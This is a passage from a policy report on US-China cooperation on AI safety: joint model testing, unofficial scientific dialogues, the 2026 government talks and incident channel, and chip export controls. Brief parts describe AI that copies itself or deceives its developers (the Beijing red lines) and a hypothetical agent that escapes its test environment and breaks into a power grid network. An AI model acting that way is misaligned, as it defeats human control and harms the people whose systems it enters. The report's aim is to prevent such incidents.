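In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the European Union tested two other models. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what the agents could do.

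### What tests among friends can show

Most of the network's members are American allies, and the others, Kenya and Singapore, have friendly relations with Washington. The joint tests therefore cannot show whether rivals could test models together. They fit the trust-first claim, under which only states that trust each other will run such tests. But they also fit the other two claims, because China had no institute to send in 2024 and nobody has reported that China asked to join and was refused.

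The American government also sees the network partly as a way to compete. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American institute takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", a purpose that would make Chinese membership awkward.

Even these friendly governments mostly used public questions to test models that anyone could download. Outside the network, the United States and Britain went further in 2024 by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model before its release. This suggests that a close alliance helps when tests involve secrets.

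An alliance does not guarantee access, however, because companies own the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports that Britain's institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and notes that Anthropic had already declined to submit a model once in the previous month. Competition can also prevent testing within one country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to test each other's public models. If a Chinese company refused to let American scientists test its model, its reasons might also be unrelated to politics.

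The United States is not listed as a participant in the July 2025 test, although it led the first test and helped analyse the second. It stayed in the network, and its institute hosted the members in San Diego that December.

### From tests to common methods

Since 2025 the network has concentrated on writing down how to test. After the San Diego meeting, the members published a list of agreed principles. Under these, testers should decide in advance what they want to learn, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also say whether they tried to get the best possible performance from a model or tested it as ordinary users would. This choice had made the American reading score differ from the other two.

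The members could not agree on how much to publish. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that publishing methods can help others reproduce a dangerous ability. Canada's institute later proposed that testers explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons and ways around a model's safeguards.

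In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, mainly for independent testing organisations. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will work on guidance for agents next, but does not mention a fourth joint test. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on the risks of the most advanced AI and to explore coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

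A month later, nine governments and nine companies gave the network some political support. They signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November recognising that the network could make test results easier to compare, and agreed to publish findings that were not sensitive in a standard format. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists only four of the network's ten members as signatories: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. The United States and China did not sign. The companies that signed included OpenAI and Anthropic, which promised to support independent testing "where appropriate", a condition that leaves them free to refuse.

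### What rivals could share

Rivals would have to choose their subjects more carefully than allies do. In 2025 Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors examined the options in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They identify four hazards:

- Safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human feedback, for example, makes them safer but also more useful.
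- Joint work can help a rival more than it helps the state sharing its knowledge, especially if that state is ahead.
- Scientists may have to reveal other national secrets. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's computer networks, they need to know where those networks are weak.
- A rival can use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

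The table summarises how the four hazards apply to each area of work.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to a rival | Other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely in most cases | Small if they confirm what both sides already know | Possible, such as details of chips or data centre security | A backdoor could let a state fake compliance |
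| Protocols and good practice | Very little | Very little | Little, if they stay with common knowledge | No direct access, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
| Shared software and computers | Possible, but probably small | Possible, though partners could notice | Depends on what each side contributes | Backdoors, or misuse of computing power |
| Tests of models | Indirect, if developers train towards the test | Real for techniques that bring out a model's full ability | High for weapons and hacking, low for bias | Small for shared questions, larger with access to models |

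Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and protocols are easier for rivals to share than infrastructure or tests. They judged the hazards carefully but did not measure them. They also left the benefits of cooperation for later research, so the easiest areas may not be the most valuable. All the authors worked at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might rate the hazards differently. For example, data centre inspections may look riskier to a government that is behind and wants to hide how far behind it is.

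The risk of cooperation depends as much on the subject as on the type of work. Rivals could jointly test models for bias at little risk, but developing a method for verifying chips together might expose valuable designs.

### Sharing a method and sharing a result

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute both want to know whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. They could begin by agreeing on a protocol that sets how many attempts a model gets, whether testers remove its safeguards first, who grades the answers and how to report uncertainty. The network has already published much of this kind of advice. Neither institute would learn anything about the other's models or gain access to its computers, and the protocol would not make any model more capable.

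A method for checking how much computing power a company used to train a model would be nearly as safe. The two sides could develop it in the open and pay outsiders to look for backdoors. The main danger would be revealing how their chips work.

Exchanging the results of biological tests is very different. A result detailed enough to be useful to another scientist would include the questions, the instructions that produced the best answers, and a score for each step in making a pathogen. The questions would show which steps specialists consider hardest. The instructions might work on the recipient's models and immediately make them more capable. A weapons programme could use the scores to choose a model for each step and to measure its progress. Testers with access to an unreleased model might also be able to copy it or tamper with it.

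The institutes could choose to exchange only a verdict, such as "this model passed the agreed threshold". That would reveal much less, but the recipient could not check it. A government that wants its rival to slow down also has a reason to exaggerate. With an agreed protocol, the recipient would at least know what the verdict meant. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early experiments with secure systems that keep test data private, which might eventually let outsiders check a verdict without seeing the questions.

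Rivals learn the least about how large a danger is from the work they can share most safely. They still need to share it, because without a common protocol two honest institutes can score the same model nine points apart.

### Unofficial meetings

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors.

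The best-known meetings about severe risks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum helps to organise. Two of Bucknall's co-authors, including Siddiqui, worked at the forum. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, joined them in Shanghai.

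| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, and at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its developers |
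| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that states can verify, and proof of safety from developers |

These statements are more specific than most government declarations. But the participants spoke only for themselves, and people who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic risk are more worried about it than most of their colleagues.

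Some of the Beijing wording may have reached an official text. The scientists wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". Two months later, the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit used the same four words about AI that copies itself. The phrase could have come from elsewhere, since researchers were already discussing the danger. China did not sign the Seoul statement, so even if the scientists influenced it, the two governments did not agree on the wording there.

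A wider group met in Singapore in April 2025. Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise* puts attendance at more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments. They included researchers from leading American AI companies and from Chinese universities. The resulting Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. Scientists published a new edition in 2026.

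The consensus is about which questions to study, so people can support it even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The US and Chinese governments can fund the research without accepting any finding about danger. The consensus is therefore a good starting point for cooperation but a poor substitute for a shared risk assessment.

Since 2019, Brookings and CISS have run a separate unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that includes former officials as well as researchers. Participants discussed human control of nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in 2024. The dialogue may have helped prepare the agreement, but officials were also discussing the subject, so its contribution is hard to judge.

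### China's own institute

In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association, a coalition rather than a single laboratory, serves as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

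This structure makes it easy for foreign scientists to find a Chinese partner but harder to know whether that partner speaks for the government. Some members test models themselves and have close links to ministries. CAICT, for example, organised voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed by the end of 2024. Other members are mainly academic. Many of the association's contacts abroad come through people, such as Yao, who also attend the unofficial dialogues.

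China has also invited others to join its own projects. Tanner and colleagues report that at a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026, CAICT called on organisations worldwide to pool their tests and their capacity to run them. The Western-led network met in Seoul within days of this call. If each group develops its own methods, American and Chinese scientists could end up with results they cannot compare. The official dialogue between the two governments is planned to cover testing practice and may offer a way to avoid this.

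### Would exchange help a rival?

Critics fear that such exchanges will give away an advantage. The United States has the stronger models, so its scientists probably know more that a rival could use, and nobody can take back a technique once a rival has learned it. Given the four hazards, this objection is serious for biological test results and methods for bringing out a model's full ability, but much weaker for protocols that are already public.

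A leading state can also benefit from giving safety technology away. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American officials could see that an accidental Soviet explosion would endanger Americans, whether or not they trusted Moscow. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked, which may not be true of the best AI safeguards.

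Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials also argue that safety talks with China give Washington valuable insight into the country's progress and weaknesses. But Chinese participants can learn about American AI in the same way, so the argument is unlikely to persuade critics who think the United States has more to hide.

Another concern is that a government could send respected scientists to international meetings and take credit for acting responsibly while changing nothing at home. It could also use shared standards for commercial gain. Bucknall and colleagues note that world trade rules favour international standards over national ones, which has given Chinese organisations cover to make foreign companies in China follow standards that those organisations had themselves promoted. But they argue that such misuse is the exception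 and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

That reply is reasonable for technical standards, which companies can examine before adopting them. It is less reassuring about promises of good behavior, because a foreign scientist at a friendly meeting in Beijing or San Francisco still cannot see what happens inside a laboratory. The risk of giving cover is smallest when participants produce something others can use and check, such as a test that a scientist in another country can repeat.

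## Government talks between the United States and China

Scientists can agree on how to test an AI model, but a promise between countries to warn each other when one goes wrong has to come from their governments. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and their second in September 2026. They have since agreed to meet again and to set up an incident channel, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work.

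### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI risks. According to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), this was the first time the two countries' leaders had publicly acknowledged the subject. When officials met in Geneva six months later, the Americans wanted to discuss the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation talked mainly about American export controls, which it thought Washington had designed to hold back China's AI industry. These complaints left little time to discuss risks that both countries faced.

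The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China's Foreign Ministry brought officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. Beijing apparently saw the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier talks on climate change. On that view, a friendly meeting is a success even if neither side learns anything new about AI.

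Officials had described the Geneva meeting as the first of several. The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it never took place under Biden. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks, given how fast the technology was developing.

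Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy, and Washington had been urging Beijing to adopt it, so only China's agreement to state it was new. Neither government could check what software the other used in its nuclear command system. But the promise required little of them, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine make the decision, and each had reason to fear the other doing so.

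### Four months of preparation

Trump and Xi revived the talks at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) reports that on the flight home, Trump told reporters the two leaders had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, Trump answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time."

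A few days later, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, on promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but he named no particular danger. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that they meant different things by "stability". Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the relationship.

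Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to prevent non-state actors from obtaining powerful AI models. He said they could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. Chinese officials expected to spend a month deciding which ministries to send. They wanted technical exchanges rather than political talks, which suggests that China had changed its approach since Geneva or had always been more interested in the technical side than it seemed.

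Suspicion about motives continued during the preparations. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected more American restrictions. Yet officials kept meeting. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 gathering in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies.

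Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, less than two weeks after American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation. China's Commerce Ministry later described the AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of trade talks, which also covered tariff cuts and a trade truce. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry planned to handle the follow-up through the same trade channel.

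This arrangement put economic officials in charge of a subject that security officials and diplomats had handled in Geneva. Bessent and He already met regularly and could speak for their presidents, which probably helped the dialogue start. But neither the US Treasury nor China's Commerce Ministry specialises in testing AI models, and a tariff dispute could now interrupt talks about AI accidents.

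### Two versions of one agreement

Trump did not want the next summit, in Washington, to produce new limits on AI. On the morning of 24 September, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control that same day, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. The two positions are compatible if Xi meant safeguards in general, not joint rules, but Trump's description of China's view was at best incomplete.

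The governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American wording is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes. The Chinese wording is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
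|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

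The two governments' statements are nearly identical in substance, so the negotiators had evidently agreed on most of the wording, but the statements use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese government kept using "AI", so either Chinese officials had not agreed to the new term or they had agreed only that Americans could use it.

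The difference could matter once officials have to define an incident. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. By that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover a reckless AI agent of ordinary ability. American officials clearly do not intend this, but an agreement on which incidents to report must first specify which systems it covers.

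The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The governments have not explained how it would relate to the AI channel, or which of the two an officer should use if an AI system disrupted a military network. The Associated Press article *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

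### What Shenzhen produced

Bessent described the American agenda for the next summit in a speech in New York on 10 November. The dialogue aimed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents and warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

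Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's summary of their meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI.

| Subject | American accounts | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | AI must always remain under human control |
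| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Not mentioned |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Not mentioned |
| Safety rules | Trump said the two leaders would work on reasonable rules | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks |

The most specific result concerns military decisions. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne published the Reuters report on the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

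If Bessent's account is accurate, the principle now extends well beyond nuclear weapons. But it is hard to tell how far, because he also described it as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That wording would allow an AI system to choose targets once a commander had approved an operation. It is also unclear what "involved" means, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

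Xi's call for human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but it concerned AI in general, and China's summary does not mention military decisions. Only the US side has reported the agreement on military AI, so it is weaker evidence of a shared view than the nuclear principle, which both governments published in 2024.

The reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is a financial news site, and the phrase does not appear in China's summary. Reuters covered a Fox News interview that Trump gave the same day. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) relays his statement in that interview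 that both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules. This suggests that the leaders discussed the subject, but it does not show that they agreed on a rule. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

The governments had promised an exchange in November, but it is unclear whether officials held one apart from the leaders' meeting. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the summit as the exchange. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese summary describes a separate session on AI, and no later announcement seems to have clarified this. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

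### What an incident channel needs

Setting up a phone line for an incident channel is easy, but officials also need to know whom to call and when, how to describe what has happened, and how quickly the other side must reply. The two governments have published very little on any of this.

| Part of the channel | What officials must decide | What the governments have announced |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Which office sends and receives alerts, at any hour, and what it may say without asking permission | No office |
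| Reporting threshold | How serious an incident must be, and how soon to report it | Only "incidents" in the September texts |
| Common classification | Shared terms for the cause, severity and present state of an incident | Nothing |
| Duty to answer | How soon the other side must confirm an alert, and what it owes in return | Nothing |

Contact points are difficult to choose because the people who understand AI models seldom have the authority to speak for their government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both countries. In the United States, at least nine agencies and White House offices hold some relevant knowledge or power, including the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and the Treasury. An alert sent to the Treasury might reach people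 who could call the president but could not read the technical evidence, while staff at the testing centre would have the opposite problem. The simplest remedy would be a joint office in each capital, with technical staff on duty and a senior official on call.

American officials have described the threshold for using the channel in several ways. Lim and Kok report that in September Bessent proposed alerts for incidents that could threaten national security. In November he spoke of "serious incidents". These standards differ, since a leak of a million medical records would be serious without threatening national security. A brief intrusion into a missile warning system could threaten national security even if it did no damage. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

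The common classification that Sun recommends would save time, because an official could send a short code before translators had finished the full report. Early in an incident, investigators may not know whether an agent disobeyed its instructions, followed bad ones or came under a criminal's control, so the system would also need a "cause unknown" category and a way to correct the classification later.

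The plans also leave out companies, as Harjani pointed out to Lim and Kok. A developer will usually learn of an accident before its government does, and it may prefer to investigate quietly. A government can't alert another to an accident it doesn't know about, so alerts can only be as fast as domestic rules require companies to report. The 72-hour deadline that the GCSP article proposed for such reports would suit a study of past accidents but would be far too slow for a crisis.

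### An intruder in the network

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent to find weak points in computer systems. At midnight in Beijing the agent escapes from its test environment, and by three o'clock it has entered the network of a Chinese electricity company. Chinese engineers see that someone is using American servers to copy plans of the grid. They would see much the same thing whether an American intelligence agency had sent the agent, criminals had stolen it, or nobody controlled it.

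The company notices the intrusion at five o'clock and tells the American government at eight. The government has to decide what to put in its alert to China. If it says only that the intrusion was an accident, China learns little, because an attacker would say the same.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects Washington to claim an accident in 90 percent of accidents and 60 percent of attacks, since a false denial carries little risk. The claim then raises Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50 to 60 percent. Now suppose the alert also contains the agent's activity records and a way to shut it down, which Beijing expects Washington to provide in 70 percent of accidents and 10 percent of attacks. The estimate then rises to about 88 percent because Beijing has better evidence, even though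 it trusts Washington no more than before.

A useful first alert would therefore contain things that Chinese engineers could check within minutes:

- the servers and accounts that the agent was using
- the time it escaped
- whether the company has stopped it
- what it might have left behind in the network.

The alert would have been much more convincing if it had arrived at two o'clock, before the intrusion, because a government planning a secret attack has no reason to warn the target. This is an argument for reporting early, even with an incomplete explanation.

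But early and detailed reports are risky for the sender. The activity records would show Chinese specialists what the agent could do and perhaps how its developer trained it. The developer might also face lawsuits. Washington could reduce the risk by sending the server addresses and shutdown method at once and negotiating over the rest, but Beijing might suspect that the withheld records showed an order to attack.

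The problem is harder if the agent runs on a model whose weights anyone can download. If someone in a third country used a Chinese model of this kind to break into an American hospital, the developer could not see who was running the copy or switch it off, and Beijing might know less about the attack than the hospital did. A channel that required each government to answer for "its" models would make Beijing answer for the actions of people it doesn't know. Limiting the channel to systems that companies operate themselves would avoid this, but would miss many of the attacks that the two countries say they fear.

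### Unanswered calls

The United States and China have several direct lines, but Chinese officials have often declined to use them during a crisis. The two governments set up a presidential hotline in 1998. Lim and Kok recall that when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in May 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Bill Clinton waited about a week for Jiang Zemin to take a call. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island, American diplomats spent hours trying to find someone who would answer.

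A direct line between the defence ministries followed in 2008. It did not help in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, who refused. His ministry said Washington had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

That explanation is the best evidence in this record for the trust-first claim. Beijing treated talks as something good relations make possible, whereas the Americans wanted them because relations were bad. China also has more practical reasons for silence. In its centralised system, officials may be unable to speak until the leadership has decided on a position. Some Chinese strategists also worry that dependable crisis lines would make American forces bolder near China's coast.

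American and Chinese military leaders have sometimes spoken by phone despite distrust between their governments. In October 2020 and January 2021, when relations were very poor, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called General Li Zuocheng after intelligence reports suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Li took the calls, and Milley assured him that no attack was coming.

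The closest precedent for an AI channel is a September 2015 agreement on cybercrime. President Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would respond promptly to requests for information about malicious activity on computer networks, and they planned a hotline for problems with those responses. The AI channel still has no such duty to respond. But the regular ministerial meetings that supported the 2015 agreement lapsed after 2017, as relations worsened.

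### What Washington and Moscow did differently

During the Cuban missile crisis, important messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Eight months later, in June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line. Written messages gave each side time to translate, think and consult. Operators were always present on both sides and tested the line every hour by sending passages from literature and other harmless texts, so they would find any fault within the hour.

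The link proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, American aircraft took off to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. Soviet officials could check this message against what their own ships and radar observed. An AI alert would need to allow the same kind of check.

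In 1971 the superpowers added rules about when to use the line. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems if these could create such a risk. The word "unexplained" is especially relevant to AI, because it meant a government had to report an incident before it understood the cause. In 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres in both capitals, which exchanged routine notices about missiles and inspections, so the staff would already be used to handling messages from the other side when a serious one came.

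Washington and Moscow built all this while deeply distrusting each other, which supports the shared-danger claim. But they had just come close to nuclear war, and their leaders did not need a scientific report to recognise the danger. American and Chinese leaders have not had an equally frightening experience with AI.

The superpowers' agreements also left a large gap because they covered weapons but not civilian accidents, which governments had a strong reason to keep quiet about out of embarrassment. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, governments agreed on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. An AI accident would probably also be civilian.

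### How to read the talks

The 2026 talks show that governments can hold official discussions and reach an agreement in principle despite deep suspicion. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that rival states need political trust before they can talk. The governments met while Washington was accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, and three days before the Shenzhen summit the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne reports that Bessent praised the agreement on military AI but also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

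But relations between the two presidents were also good in 2026. They had met three times by November and extended a trade truce. Both rounds of AI talks followed a successful summit, and the second round planned under Biden never happened. The talks may therefore depend on the leaders' goodwill, even if that goodwill is well short of political trust. A better test would be whether officials keep meeting after a serious quarrel over Taiwan or trade.

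Events so far have not contradicted Chen's view that substance will come only after trust, because the governments have promised little beyond exchanging views. They have not jointly published an estimate of any danger, a list of dangers ranked by importance, or a method for measuring them. Exchanging test methods, as Bessent proposed, would bring them closer to a shared risk assessment. The United States expects this exchange, but China has not publicly confirmed it.

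American analysts disagree about whether the talks should be more ambitious. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* for combining targeted dialogue with continued pressure. One goal would be safety agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, would use the dialogue to define red lines for matters such as cyber operations, biosecurity and stolen models. Brookings considers both aims too ambitious for the next phase, and objects that McGuire treats the dialogue like an arms control negotiation.

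The more modest approach suits the talks for now, since the two sides have not yet named a contact point. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise want the governments to get used to talking before an emergency, in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. The American and Soviet experience supports them, because hourly tests and routine notices kept the lines ready for the rare urgent message. American and Chinese officials could begin without revealing any secrets by sending a monthly test message and jointly reviewing an accident that is already public.

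A common classification of incidents would probably be the most useful next step. Officials would have to agree on whether an agent that copies itself to outside servers is more serious than one that steals data, and on how much damage makes an incident an emergency. Judging severity together is part of a shared risk assessment, and officials could do it without disclosing anything about an unreleased model.

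## War, sanctions and trade restrictions as obstacles

American and Chinese officials began talking about AI accidents in 2026 while their governments were restricting each other's trade. Conflicts like this can obstruct cooperation on AI safety in three ways. A law can forbid contact. Researchers can avoid even legal contact for fear of an investigation or losing a grant. Officials can decide that a rival's talk of safety is a cover for containment, an effort to hold back their country's economy and technology. A government can repeal a law quickly, but researchers' fear and officials' suspicion may last for years.

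### American chip controls

AI developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train their models, and American companies design most of the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. A year later, it restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and required licences to sell it to 21 more countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Chinese-owned companies outside China have also needed licences since November 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that officials restated this requirement on 31 May 2026, about two weeks after Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing.

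Washington has sometimes loosened its export controls. In January 2026 it began judging licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. About ten Chinese companies received permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. But *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that very few had arrived by July and that Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. Beijing probably wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, so American offers to sell more may do little to reassure it.

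A Chinese company that could not buy chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance in total across linked data centres. By Nvidia's published figures, an H200 provides nearly 16,000 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. That is about one percent of the number each approved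 Chinese buyer had permission to buy.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned customers. Officials fear that chips sent to these countries will end up in Chinese hands.

The rule's stated purpose was to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, did not mention AI accidents in its announcement, but it disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury, Scott Bessent's department, therefore helped write new restrictions on Chinese companies that came out six days after it offered, on 10 November, to exchange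 safety-testing methods with China.

China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised "necessary measures". Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Chinese companies can still use foreign data centres to run content recommendation systems and rent computing power inside the United States. The second exception suggests that Washington wants to be able to supervise Chinese users as well as limit their computing power.

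None of these rules forbids American and Chinese scientists from discussing AI safety. American export controls exempt published research, so scientists do not need a licence to compare public tests or sign a joint statement. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a licence requirement for the weights of some unpublished AI models, which might have stopped an American company from letting Chinese testers examine one. The Trump administration never enforced the requirement and repealed it in the November rule, though other rules could still apply to such a test.

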